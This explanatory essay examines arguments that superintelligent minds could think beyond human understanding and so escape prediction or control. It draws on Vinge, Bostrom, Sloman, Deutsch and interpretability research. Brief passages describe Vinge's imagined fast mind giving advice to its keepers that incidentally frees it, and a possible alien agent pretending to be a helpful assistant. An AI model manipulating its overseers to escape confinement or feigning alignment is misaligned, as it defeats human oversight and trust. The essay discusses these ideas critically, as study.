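# Does Cognition Extend Far Beyond Human Knowledge, and What Would That Mean for a Superintelligence?

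## What does it mean to say that cognition extends far beyond human knowledge?

Cognition is taking in information, reasoning about it and deciding what to believe or do. People all do this in broadly the same way, with brains of similar size and design. A number of philosophers and computer scientists hold that human thinking is a small sample of what is possible, and that other minds could reason far better than people do, perhaps in ways no person could follow. The claim matters in practice because several companies say they are trying to build such a mind, usually called a superintelligence, which means a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Many who accept the claim conclude that people could not predict or control what a superintelligence would do.

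The argument for that conclusion has five steps, though writers who rely on it seldom set all of them down:

1. Possible minds vary far more than human minds do.
2. Humans are not near the ceiling of what a mind can achieve.
3. Some possible minds could reason in ways that people cannot follow.
4. Therefore people cannot predict what such a mind would do.
5. Therefore people cannot control it.

Someone could accept the early steps and reject the later ones. A wide variety of minds might consist mostly of minds less capable than the human one, such as a beetle's, which is very different from a person's but no cause for concern. People can also understand things that outperform them. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, by methods that any patient adult can follow. The step from 3 to 4 relies on the principle that one cannot predict the exact actions of an agent more intelligent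 than oneself in the domain in question. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, calls this Vinge's principle. But people control many things that they cannot predict. An owner can keep a dog on a lead without knowing which way it will lunge. The step from 4 to 5 needs a further assumption, roughly that the mind in question is looking for a way out and will find one before anyone can stop it.

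### Not yet known, or not knowable

"Beyond human knowledge" can mean two things, and conflating them makes the argument sound stronger than it is. The weaker meaning is that people do not know something yet. Arbital gives the example of someone in the 11th century who looks at the blueprint of a 21st-century air conditioner and does not recognise it as a way of cooling a room. The example is meant to convey how a superintelligence's plans might look to people now. It does show why foresight fails, since nobody can anticipate a plan that depends on physics they have never heard of.

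But the 11th-century reader had much the same kind of brain as the engineer who drew the blueprint. She could read it if other people taught her about heat, pressure and electricity for some years. So the example supports step 4 for anyone who has not had those lessons, but it gives very little support to step 3 if "cannot follow" means "could never follow".

A thought experiment by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), illustrates the stronger meaning. Vinge imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asked whether ten centuries of a dog's life would yield a single human insight. He plainly expected that it would not, unless someone also rewired the dog's mind. Philosophers call the dog's condition cognitive closure, meaning that it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp some truth, however long it tries. The example makes it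 easy to believe that closure exists, but it does not settle whether some truths are beyond people in the way that calculus is beyond dogs.

Some things may fall in between, open to people in principle but closed in practice because there is too much to hold in one head. The economist Noah Smith, writing in Asia Times in July 2026, coined the term "cloud laws" for regularities that technology can exploit but that are too diffuse and complex for a person to intuit or explain. His main example is human language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind it and found few, and then language models began to produce fluent text without anyone having found them. Smith says humans cannot understand cloud laws, but the obstacles he describes are mostly limits of capacity, since people have small working memories and talk to each other slowly. Notes, software and division of labour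 can ease these limits to some degree, which makes them different from lacking a concept. The difference may not matter much to someone who has to decide by Friday whether to act on a machine's advice.

### Finding, checking and understanding

Suppose a cyclist has forgotten the four-digit combination to her bicycle lock. Finding it may take up to ten thousand tries. Checking a suggested combination takes seconds, because she only has to set the dials and pull. Understanding why the combination works means knowing that each dial turns a notched disc, and that the right digits line up the notches so the bolt can slide out.

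Finding an answer, checking it and understanding how it would work are separate abilities, and a person who lacks one may still have another. A small child who would never have the patience to search for the number, and does not know what is inside the lock, can still set four digits and pull. The cyclist's brother may find the number by working through the combinations and still know nothing about notches. A locksmith on the telephone cannot check the number because she cannot pull on the lock, but she knows exactly why the right one opens it.

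Calling a superintelligence "beyond us" could therefore mean three quite different things. People would build one to find answers they could not find themselves, and that ability alone seems close to harmless. Whether people can check the answers matters much more. An answer to the lock can be checked by seeing whether the lock opens. The 11th-century reader can check the air conditioner almost as easily. If someone builds it and switches it on, she can tell within the hour whether the room is cooler, even if she doesn't understand the blueprint. But she can't tell whether the gas in the pipes would poison her if it leaked. A check covers only the properties someone thought to test, and knowing what to test for takes some understanding.

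Much advice can't be tested directly. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) is about institutions that hand over judgment on military logistics, financial risk or critical infrastructure to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine. Such a system may be right often enough to become indispensable, which the essay calls "a dangerous bargain". A good record is some evidence that the system is reliable, but its next recommendation may concern a situation that has never come up before. People would ordinarily respond by examining the reasoning. When nobody can test an answer directly, understanding the reasoning is the main check left, so step 3 would begin to seriously weaken control in these cases.

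### Superintelligence and its three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has done more than anyone to define superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people in nearly every field, and he counted wisdom, social skills and creativity in science among those fields. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions require breadth, but neither specifies what the system must be made of or whether it must be conscious. Bostrom uses a separate term, domain-specific superintelligence, for a system that vastly surpasses people in one field and is useless outside it. In 1998 he also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual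 can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the three kinds of superintelligence that the book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it works best on tasks that split into parts they can do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, and it need not be faster or better at the things people already do.

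Only quality superintelligence clearly supports step 3. By definition, a person with enough time could have thought everything a speed superintelligence thinks. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would get through about nineteen thousand years of thinking in a week. No one would read the whole transcript, but a reader could follow any page of it.

Collectives are a slightly harder case, because a group can know how to do something that none of its members knows how to do. Smith's example in Asia Times is the German firm Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, no one at Zeiss could write down how the company does it, because the skill lies in many small tricks spread across many employees. So people already live with results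 that no single person understands, even though everyone involved thinks in ordinary human ways. This example also belongs in the awkward middle, because the whole is too much for one mind but people can understand every part of it.

Intelligence of higher quality than ours can, by definition, do things people cannot, but it is hard to know whether such intelligence is possible. Bostrom argues by analogy. Humans can do things that other animals cannot, however many of them cooperate. Some people lack one particular faculty, such as the ability to recognise a tune, but are otherwise normal, which suggests that some tasks need specialised faculties and that there may be faculties no human has. He may well be right, but the analogies only show that some creatures lack what most people have, not that people lack anything comparable. Bostrom concedes that the notion is murky, since nobody has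 encountered intelligence of higher quality than the best human intelligence.

The usual case for step 2 rests largely on speed and numbers. The reading group's guide cites Bostrom's hardware comparison, in which electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and signal to each other about two million times faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists similar advantages. AI systems can take in several books in seconds, reason faster when given more computing power, and pass what they learn directly to copies of themselves. The paper concludes that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". This argument is reasonable and sensibly qualified, but one could accept all of it without believing that any machine will ever have a thought that a person could not follow.

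The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Smith quotes, does not accept even that much. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where improvements become marginal past a certain point. He grants that machines will be faster and remember more, but he thinks people can get most of those benefits from their tools.

The gap between steps 2 and 3 is less reassuring than it looks, partly because, as Bostrom points out, any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time build the others. If quality superintelligence is possible, a mind that is only faster than ours might invent it.

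The other comes from Vinge, who thought that speed alone was enough to defeat confinement. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for them. Vinge argued that in that time the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. If he was right, step 5 does not depend on step 3, because people could lose control of a mind even if they could have understood its every thought given enough time. The argument assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on his advice.

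### Where the idea came from

Different people developed the parts of this argument for different purposes. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) supplied step 2 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* and hinted at what comes after. He imagined a machine that far surpassed any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

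He was fairly relaxed about understanding the first machine. He expected it to run on vast artificial neural circuitry and thought his own theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. He gave up only on understanding the later machines, which other machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He seems to have been too hopeful about the first machine, since people built today's large neural networks and still cannot fully explain how they work.

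Step 1 comes from a different line of work. In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, at the University of Birmingham, published "The structure of the space of possible minds". According to an extract from Ball's *The Book of Minds* (2022), Sloman wanted more systematic thinking about the vague notion of mind, drawing on animal cognition and computing as well as on people. He rejected the idea that a single boundary separates things with minds from things without. He wrote that the space of possible systems "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022); it has many divisions. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, takes the phrase to include every mind that has evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial mind that people might build. Describing how minds can differ does not rank them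 or imply that any are a threat.

Vinge introduced a sense of menace in a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded". He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind sped up, from a "strong" kind that he admitted he could not describe precisely, and he thought the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow. Part of his evidence was that his fellow science-fiction writers found their most careful extrapolations now ended in something unknowable. This is evidence about how far ahead novelists can see, and only indirectly about minds. Steps 3, 4 and 5 all appear in Vinge, though more as images than as arguments. Bostrom's 2014 book then supplied the definitions,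 and his three forms are partly a tidier version of Vinge's two.

People disagree about whether superintelligence has already arrived. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, computer programs have checked the proof, but mathematicians have yet to digest it. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied, as El Cronista reported in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, something most 17-year-olds learn to do with about twenty hours of practice. Smith had already written in July that AGI (AI with human-level general ability) or superintelligence, whichever name one prefers,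 was "certainly here". Use of the word is poor evidence, since President Trump has ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and, according to Tom's Guide in *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, some chief executives have adopted the phrase while others have not. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted by The Week in *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, reject the comparison altogether because they don't think machines and people can be placed on a single scale. Bostrom objects in the same article that current systems do not go on learning as they work, so using one is like having a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. That looks like a serious shortfall if superintelligence must cover virtually all cognitive domains, but his narrower label, domain-specific superintelligence,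 is much easier to defend for mathematics alone.

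## How large is the space of possible minds?

Step 1 of the argument, that possible minds vary far more than human minds do, is the easiest to accept, and even people who reject the later steps often accept it. Writers disagree about how much follows from it. Some infer from the size of the space that most possible minds would be cleverer than people, or beyond human understanding. Sloman, who first proposed mapping the space, intended something closer to natural history.

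Sloman wanted to describe minds by what they can and can't do. Ball reports that this included inner abilities, such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem, as well as outward behaviour. Researchers would then work out what gives each kind of mind its abilities. Sloman expected the space of minds to have many extremes, with thermostats near one of them, rather than a single scale from stupid to clever.

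A later paper, *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Sloman, 2008), pairs the space of designs with a space of niches, the sets of requirements a design might have to meet. Sloman suggests comparing designs as a good consumer report would, by listing their strengths and weaknesses in different conditions instead of giving each a total score. One of his examples is an alarm mechanism that can interrupt whatever else a mind is doing. It has to be fast, so it relies on crude pattern matching and sometimes gives false alarms. A rabbit is still better off with this mechanism, but a chess player might not be.

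*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) lists fifteen features that Sloman used in 1984 to divide up the space of possible minds. They include whether a system works serially or in parallel, whether it can model other minds and whether it can put off a goal. Fourteen of the fifteen are either-or choices, so if they were independent they would give 2^14, or 16,384, kinds of mind, far fewer than the number of plant species botanists have named. The number of possible combinations must be smaller still, since a system with no motives can't have motives about its motives.

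### Counting programs

The enormous numbers come from treating minds as computer programs. Yampolskiy argues that if minds are wholly physical, software can accurately simulate a person. A program is a string of binary digits, or bits, so every mind corresponds to a whole number.

There are 2^k different strings of exactly k bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin's *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* gives 256 for eight bits and 1,024 for ten. Adding up every length from zero to n gives the number of strings of at most n bits:

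1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n = 2^(n+1) − 1

For three bits the total is 15. For a trillion bits, which would fill a 125-gigabyte file, the total has about 300 billion digits.

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, considered all possible minds of up to a trillion bits. He argued that there are roughly two to the trillionth power of them, so a claim that they all do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has as many chances to be true. He concluded that people should distrust sentences beginning "all minds" or "no mind", which he thought usually came from imagining oneself in the mind's place. His map of possible minds, which Yampolskiy quotes, puts all of humanity in "a tiny little circle" in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life.

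This is good advice, but the number of possible minds supports it less than it seems to. The product of two neighbouring whole numbers is even in all of infinitely many cases, because one of them must be even. Some claims about all minds also hold for a reason, however many minds are possible, such as the claim that every mind must obey the physical limits on computation. When someone says that no mind would ever do a certain thing, the size of the space is a reason to ask for an argument, but it doesn't show that the argument will fail.

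Most programs are not minds. A random string of a trillion bits, run as a program, would almost certainly do nothing of interest. Yampolskiy accepts that not every program is a mind, and he points out, based on Rice's theorem, that no general test could identify the ones that are. The theorem, a 1953 result, rules out any general procedure for deciding whether a program behaves in some specified way.

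His own examples show how easily one can inflate the count. He considers counting a universal Turing machine, a minimal computer that can run any program, as a kind of mind, and the simplest one he cites has only 22 instructions. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, he takes one with a favourite number, raises the number by one and repeats. In another version, each new mind pauses a nanosecond longer after every step. Both proofs work if such differences make a new mind, but they don't show that minds can differ in the ways that worry people.

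Padding has a similar effect. Suppose a mind takes up half a trillion bits and ignores anything that comes after them. It appears among the trillion-bit strings 2^500,000,000,000 times, once for every way of filling the unused half.

*High Performance Computing of Possible Minds* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2017) concludes that most possible minds are more intelligent than human minds, because human minds can perform only a limited number of the possible cognitive algorithms. But a mind that runs an algorithm human minds can't run may, like a beetle's, be different without being more intelligent.

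"Most" also has no clear meaning for an infinite set. Half of the whole numbers are even when they are listed in the usual order, but only a third are when each even number is followed by two odd ones, though both lists include every number. The delay trick turns a single beetle's mind into infinitely many slower ones, and the argument gives no way to weigh those against the geniuses. A limit on program length would make "most" meaningful, but nobody knows which programs of up to a trillion bits are minds, let alone how clever they are.

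Yampolskiy also argues from the size of the space to step 3, the claim that some minds could reason in ways people cannot follow. He says that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some minds have many more, so a human could never fully understand them. This is true if full understanding means having a separate mental state for every state of the other mind, but people seldom understand anything that way. An odometer with enough wheels would have more possible states than a human brain, yet a ten-year-old can understand it, because each wheel moves forward when the one beside it passes nine. Whether people can understand a mind depends on whether it has a shorter description they can grasp, and counting its states does not show whether it does.

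We also can't infer from the count which minds will exist. Evolution and AI companies each produce a narrow, non-random selection, and even a kind of mind that makes up a tiny fraction of the space can be certain to exist if someone sets out to make it. For practical purposes, the important facts are where human minds are in the space and which parts of it current methods of building AI can reach.

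### Where people sit

The variety of possible minds matters for superintelligence mainly if people are not close to the upper limit of ability. There are good reasons to think they are not close to it in speed. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020) puts the speed of signals in electronic devices at around 10^8 metres per second. If that is about two million times faster than nerve signals, as Bostrom estimates, an electronic signal could travel about 300 kilometres in the time a nerve signal takes to cross a person's head. A machine the size of a small country could then pass messages across itself as quickly as a brain does. But according to the same paper, computers use only about 20% of their working power for computing and the rest for moving data.

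Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, also has room for only a few items. Most people can remember a new phone number long enough to dial it but would struggle with two.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human output runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. Its first example is the game Twenty Questions. A well-chosen yes-or-no question yields one bit, so twenty of them can distinguish about a million things. If a player can pick one of a million things in a few seconds, her thinking runs at 10 bits per second or less.

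Typing gives about the same answer. The New York Times (2024) reports the pair's finding that a fast typist, at 120 words a minute, produces only 10 bits per second. That is roughly ten characters a second, so each character carries about one bit, which is plausible because readers of English can often guess the next letter. Zheng expected champion video-game players to do better, but the estimate came out the same. The players move their fingers faster than typists but have fewer keys to choose from.

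The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* mentions an American teenager who solved a Rubik's Cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, a record at the time. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or about 65 bits of information, so the teenager averaged only about 5 bits per second. The senses take in information about 100 million times faster than people can respond to it. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* describes a possible reason suggested by Zheng and Meister. Early brains steered animals towards food and away from predators, and an animal can follow only one path at a time. Human thought may have inherited that limit.

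*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that this rate counts only information that changes the outcome of the task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not. The brain may do a vast amount of work to produce each bit, and the rate doesn't count that work. For example, someone who thinks about a marriage proposal for a month and then accepts it has produced one bit.

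So the figure shows that people act and communicate slowly, not that their thoughts are shallow. But it counts somewhat against Chollet's view that tools can give people most of a machine's advantages, because if the bottleneck is in the person, a better connection to the machine won't remove it. Zheng and Meister joke that typing through a brain implant with a very large number of channels may eventually be about as fast as making a phone call.

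Another argument that minds could be more intelligent than ours comes from history. Human brains have hardly changed in the past 20,000 years, but in that time, which is very short on an evolutionary timescale, people went from hunting and gathering to building computers. If civilisation appeared almost as soon as a species was intelligent enough to build it, then humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed.

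This is a decent argument, but it is better evidence about the minimum intelligence that civilization requires than about the maximum possible. The first aeroplane was barely good enough to fly, and far better ones were possible. The first spoon was probably close to both the worst and the best possible spoon. The date of the first city doesn't show which of these cases minds resemble.

### Brains or culture

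The historical argument also assumes that limited intelligence delayed civilisation, but the delay may have had another cause. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on an online forum, draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* to argue that accumulated culture, more than individual intelligence, made humans powerful. People copy what earlier people worked out by trial and error, and occasionally add something useful. When another ape dies, most of what it learned is lost.

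In one of the essay's examples, Arctic explorers starved in places where the Inuit lived comfortably, because the explorers did not know how to build igloos or hunt the local animals. In another, Romans and their successors used clumsy numerals for over a thousand years. No clever individual among them fixed the problem, and the better system arrived through Latin translations of Arabic texts. A modern child who can do long division had better teachers than a Roman engineer, but she is not more intelligent.

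If this is right, brains good enough for civilisation could have existed long before civilisation did, and people need not be near the minimum intelligence it requires. But the essay goes too far in concluding that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none". Chimpanzees raised and taught by people do not learn algebra. The essay attributes the difference to an inherited drive to imitate, but a brain that can absorb a whole culture has an important ability that a chimpanzee's brain lacks. Culture and brains probably both mattered, each making the other more useful.

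The essay also uses culture as a reason to doubt that a single AI could quickly get far ahead, because knowledge has to come from contact with the world and most new ideas fail when someone tries them. The author asks whether the reader would prefer an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Many scientists would take the papers. But the comparison also shows why AI might advance quickly. Language models absorb a large part of written human culture in training, which the essay itself likens to imitation. They start roughly where culture has got to, and they can read far more of it than a person can. The need to try things in the real world could slow them down from there, especially in fields where experiments take years, but it does not limit them to near-human ability.

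### One scale or many

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He thinks that viewing intelligence as a ladder, with insects at the bottom and machines about to climb past us, is as mistaken as the old ladder of evolution. Intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, such as a squirrel's ability to remember where it put several thousand acorns, so no one has found a measure that ranks a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly therefore expects AI systems to be different from people without being above them.

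Kelly and Sloman largely agree on the structure of the space. Kelly also says that people occupy a small and unusual corner of it. He strongly supports step 1 but denies that step 2, the claim that humans are far from the ceiling, makes sense.

Even if intelligence consists of many separate abilities, one mind can be better than another at all of them. The ten events of a decathlon don't reduce to a single physical skill, yet an Olympic decathlete would beat most people in all ten. A mind can also prevail without being better at everything, because a contest may not involve every ability. People decide which woods to cut down, even though squirrels are far better at remembering where acorns are buried.

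Kelly's stronger argument is that every design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be the best possible at everything, and a general-purpose one will lose to specialists. This is true when the designs have similar resources. A modern phone is a worse camera than the best modern camera, but it is a better camera, map and calculator than most people could have bought in 1990. A superintelligence would only have to outdo people across nearly all domains, not beat every specialised machine as well. Kelly's prediction that no single machine will outdo people at everything they do may turn out to be right, but trade-offs between possible minds do not guarantee it.

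### How alien are today's systems?

A randomly chosen mind would probably be very strange, but companies train today's language models mostly on text that people wrote, then adjust them using human instructions and preferences. This training strongly favors learning human categories, because those categories make human writing predictable.

On one account, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, a model first learns to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. If so, familiar psychological words might describe the assistant fairly well. The same work contrasts this with a darker possibility, that an underlying agent with alien goals is only pretending to be that assistant. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) discusses both ideas and distinguishes several meanings of "alien". A system might have an odd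 mixture of strengths, goals that people dislike, or ideas that no person was likely to think of, all of which people could describe in ordinary language. The paper is about a stranger kind of system, one that uses concepts for which people have no equivalent.

Different training runs may produce similar minds. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as AI models become more capable, they tend towards the same internal representation of the world, even if one learned from images and another from text. A representation is a pattern of activity inside the network. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether things with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. For example, two networks partly agree if both place violins close to cellos and far from drainpipes. Convergence would matter a great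 deal for step 1, because it would mean that learning about the same world leads capable minds to a small part of the space, however large the whole is.

A 2026 test by Gröger, Wen and Brbić supports a weaker version of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis. They corrected the similarity measures for model size and found much less evidence that whole representations converge, but different models still agreed on which items are close neighbours. Two networks may both place violins beside cellos, for example, but place music at different distances from plumbing. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It suggests that different models learn many of the same local facts about which things are alike, and that the overall arrangement is less constrained than Huh and colleagues thought.

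Agreement between machines would not make them human-like. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on the same concept and people might still be unable to understand it. They propose looking for such concepts, which they call xeno-representations. These are the distinctions a model uses that remain after setting aside those that match human concepts, such as refusal or location.

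Part of their case is another counting argument. People can write down only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that there are more ways than that to divide an infinite set into two groups. If a network had infinitely many internal states, some divisions of those states would therefore have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, so someone could in principle describe any division by listing the states in one group, but the list might be very long. N states have 2^N divisions, so a network with only 300 states has more divisions than there are atoms in the observable universe.

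This argument has the same weakness as counting programs, and Pierucci and colleagues are careful about it. Nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary and don't affect what the model does. The argument shows that there is room for alien concepts, but the model may not have any.

The paper's other point is better. Researchers who study the inside of language models usually start with a concept they already have, such as deception, and look for it. Methods that start without one still tend to succeed only when people can label what they find. So it is not surprising that the field has found almost only familiar concepts, and unfamiliar ones could have gone unnoticed.

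To get around this, the paper proposes starting with the model. Researchers would look for an internal pattern that recurs reliably, change it, and check whether the model's behaviour changes consistently. They would try to name the pattern only afterwards. In one invented example, a pattern responds to a deceptive promise, a false ending in a piece of music, an exception in a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. "Broken expectation" roughly covers all four, but the pattern might represent something more exact. If every label they tried failed while the effects stayed stable, the pattern would be a candidate xeno-representation.

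A failed label is hard to interpret because it could mean several things. The paper notes that Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, where English has one, but English speakers can see the difference and learn the extra word in a minute. A pattern inside a model might be as easy to learn, take years of study, or remain permanently beyond human understanding. The proposed tests could show that nobody understands a pattern yet, but could not rule out that someone will later.

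Even the mildest of these cases could matter for safety. People monitor models for things they can name, such as deception or power-seeking, so they could miss a dangerous pattern that has no name. So far, though, the case for alien concepts in language models rests mostly on the possibility that they exist where nobody has looked.

How long models stay close to human concepts may depend on how companies train them. *Limits to Learning* recounts how AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed within days the skill people had built up over centuries. It had no human games to copy, so nothing in its training favoured human ways of thinking about Go. Companies now train language models partly by trial and error too, on tasks where a computer can score the answer. The more a model learns this way, the less reason there is to expect it to think in concepts people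 already use.

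## Are there truths that people could never understand?

Step 3 of the argument is strongest if there are concepts that people could never understand. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such concepts exist, mostly without considering machines, and they disagree partly about what counts as understanding something.

### The case for closure

The British philosopher McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* to describe a mind's inability to form the concepts it would need to understand something. Monkeys may be able to understand things that rats can't, and humans may understand things that monkeys can't. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons still exist. Human brains also evolved, with their own strengths and blind spots, so McGinn sees no reason to expect them to be able to understand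 everything.

He also describes an imaginary creature whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human minds worked. The creature could never form the idea of an atom. It might still notice that ice melts and wonder why, so a mind can recognise a problem whose answer it can't understand. A dog, by contrast, isn't even puzzled by calculus. If some truths are beyond people in the way calculus is beyond a dog, people would have no sense that anything was missing.

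McGinn thinks people can't understand how brains produce consciousness. He says some natural property of the brain must explain it, but introspection shows people only their experiences and not how those depend on the brain. He expects the study of brain tissue to fail as well. He argues that anyone who had the full theory would understand how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes, and would therefore know what that experience is like. People seem unable to know that, so he concludes that the theory is beyond them too. But a doctor can know exactly how alcohol affects the brain without ever having been drunk. McGinn has to insist that the doctor's theory leaves something out, and whether it does is the point in dispute.

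The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. In an exchange on chomsky.info (2020), he treats the division as relative to the organism, so a mystery for people might be a problem for another creature. One of his usual examples is a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one whose correct turns follow the prime numbers. He thinks a mind's scope and limits have the same source. A child can learn a language from scattered examples because her brain already favours certain kinds of grammar, and a brain that favours some hypotheses must neglect others.

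Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, extended the claim to every finite mind, which would include any machine. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) reports his argument that any such mind has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He called this condition epistemic boundedness. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of a book by McGinn for the London Review of Books, Fodor wrote that, in McGinn's view, we are either not smart enough to solve the problem of consciousness or "smart in the wrong way". If Fodor was right about finite minds, there would also be thoughts that a superintelligence couldn't think, though not necessarily the same ones that we can't.

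In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues that there might be truths people could never understand, because the world is what it is whether or not anyone can think about it. He asks the reader to imagine people who never develop past a mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, but it would still be true. In the same way, he argues, there might be beings who understand things that we never could.

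These arguments make closure easy to believe in, but McGinn, Chomsky and Nagel mostly show only that it is possible. Fodor claims more, but his argument has a gap, because a structure that limits how a mind represents things need not limit what it can represent. For example, a computer file uses only two symbols but can hold the text of any book ever written.

### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, builds his case on that gap. He holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay from 2019, gives the computational part of the argument in a few lines, and he has set out the rest in interviews and in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. It goes roughly like this:

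1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a certain small set of basic operations can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. For example, a laptop can run a game written for an old console by imitating the console's operations one by one.
3. The human brain is a universal computer of this kind.
4. So the brain's hardware can fall short of another mind's only in speed or memory, and technology can make up either.
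5. People already run the right kind of software, a program that guesses at explanations and corrects them.
6. So no explanation is out of reach.

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch discussed this suggestion with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *David Deutsch*. One possibility they considered is that the aliens have some special hardware that people lack. Deutsch replied that any such part would work by exchanging signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial part that sent the same signals would work just as well.

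He is harsher about the idea that people might lack something other than speed, memory or parts. In the book he says this amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, and compares it to belief in the supernatural. That seems unfair to McGinn, who insists that consciousness has a natural explanation. Something can be natural even if a species can't conceive of it, as monkeys can't conceive of electrons.

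Patel cited a survey that put more than a fifth of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, where people have trouble adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people are universal explainers if they cannot explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except in cases of brain damage, a problem so common must be one of software. He mentioned a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn, and relatives who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

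Patel then brought up identical twins who grow up in different families and still have similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that nobody has measured. This is possible, but an unmeasured cause could be used to defend almost any theory. Later in the same interview, Deutsch rejects claims that a problem is insoluble on the grounds that people could say the same about anything. The dispute matters less than it seems to, because even if every healthy person could learn what the cleverest person knows, there could still be truths that none of them could understand.

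Patel also asked why we should think that every interesting problem can be solved. Deutsch said that no experiment could settle this, but that anyone who calls a problem insoluble should explain why. Mathematicians have explained why some questions are insoluble, and he doesn't think these cases threaten understanding. If a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still call the function *f* and study its properties. They would lose some predictions but keep the theory. Asking for an explanation is a good reply to someone who merely feels that a problem is too hard, but the claim that everything can be explained also needs support.

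### Running a program and understanding it

A real machine is universal in a weaker sense than an ideal one, because the proof that one machine can imitate every other assumes unlimited memory and time, which no brain or laptop has. Deutsch acknowledges this and relies on technology to supply more. But his account of history shows how large the gap between ability in principle and ability in practice can be. He thinks our ancestors had adequate brains for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress in that time because their cultures suppressed new ideas.

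His remarks about apes weaken his case more. He told Patel that someone could probably program an ape with a full human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, and that its memory would probably be large enough. If so, ape brains pass the hardware test too, but no ape understands quantum mechanics. The procedure wouldn't help the ape understand it either, because the result would be a person in an ape's body. A human brain might be able to run a superintelligence's thoughts in the same sense, but the one who understood them might no longer be the original person.

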